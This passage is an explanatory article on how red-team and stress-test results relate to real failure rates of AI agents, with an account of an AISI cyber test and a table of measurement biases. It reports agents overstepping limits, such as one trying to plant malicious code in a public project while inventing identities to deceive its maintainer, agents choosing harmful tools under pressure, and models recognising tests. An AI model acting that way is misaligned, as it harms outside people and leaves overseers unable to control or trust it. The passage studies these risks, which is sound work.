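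Red teams that rely on tricks may miss this kind of failure. Deadlines and broken tools are common in ordinary work, and dangerous software commands often have unremarkable names. But the benchmark's 79% rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, where safe tools usually work and a harmful shortcut is not always available. If one ordinary task in 10,000 created a conflict as severe as those in the benchmark, and the agent chose the harmful tool in 79% of those conflicts, it would choose that tool in about 8 of every 100,000 tasks. No one has measured how common such conflicts are. Milder conflicts, which are probably more frequent, would add some failures.

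### Ten agent runs in a British cyber test

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published *Incident Report*, which describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

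AISI was measuring the models' hacking skills, and no one was trying to make them attack outsiders. But the conditions were far from ordinary. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it seem that the agent could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. Agents sometimes misbehaved even when the instructions were correct.

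The accounts differ on what the agents knew they were allowed to do. AISI says it hadn't specifically told them not to use the internet in this way or to avoid deceiving people. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested*, OpenAI says that in both actions its agent used the internet in ways the prompt had forbidden. Breaking an explicit rule would be a different failure from guessing wrongly about an unstated one.

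The overall rate was 10 in 122 runs, or 8.2%, but it varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model with restricted access, misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. They were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 1 of 35 runs, which is compatible with any rate from about 0.07% to 15%. In OpenAI's replay of internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.135% of the same model's answers. Even ignoring the differences in definitions and units, AISI's sample is too small to show that Sol's rate was higher in the cyber test.

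AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely this behaviour is elsewhere and has seen no clear sign of it outside tests. Ordinary users don't have these models in these configurations, so 8.2% is probably much too high as an estimate for public products. But customers do give agents internet access and badly specified tasks, and a jailbreak test would not measure how agents behave in those conditions.

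The agents' beliefs about the test also make the result harder to interpret. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the Mythos 5 agent decided GitHub, the site that hosts the software project, was probably real, but apparently still thought the developers were part of the exercise. A model that believes its targets are fictional may behave worse than it would in ordinary use. AISI has since scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations. That sample is much larger, but it still consists entirely of tests.

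### The direction of error by test condition

The table shows whether treating an attack or stress-test result as a natural failure rate is likely to overstate or understate that rate. The error sizes come from single experiments and are not general correction factors.

| Condition | Likely error | Measured size |
|---|---|---|
| The search finds inputs that ordinary use doesn't produce | Too high | Realistic images reduced adversarial errors by 90% for Kindermans and Staats |
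| The test uses prompts that earlier models failed | Too high | 60 to 1,200 times in three categories for GPT-5.4 |
| The test allows many attempts per goal | Too high | 13 times for Claude Opus 4.5 with 100 attempts, compared with one |
| The test leaves out a product's filters and monitoring | Too high | Not measured |
| The test creates conflicts or permissions that are rare in ordinary use | Too high | Not measured |
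| The attackers look for a different failure | Usually too low | Unknown for sycophancy; one GPT-5 model failed 3% to 7% of jailbreak tests but 73% of hard mental-health tests |
| The test uses one wording of each request | Often too low | About 8,000 times for one request to Phi-4, if 25 wordings are equally common |
| The test uses only short conversations | Too low | Not published |
| The test leaves out pressure or harmless-sounding tool names | Too low | Nearly 4 times for o4-mini from tool names alone |
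| The judge misses real failures | Too low | 5 times for one judge of customer-transaction agents |
| The model recognises the test | Usually too low, sometimes too high | Not measured |
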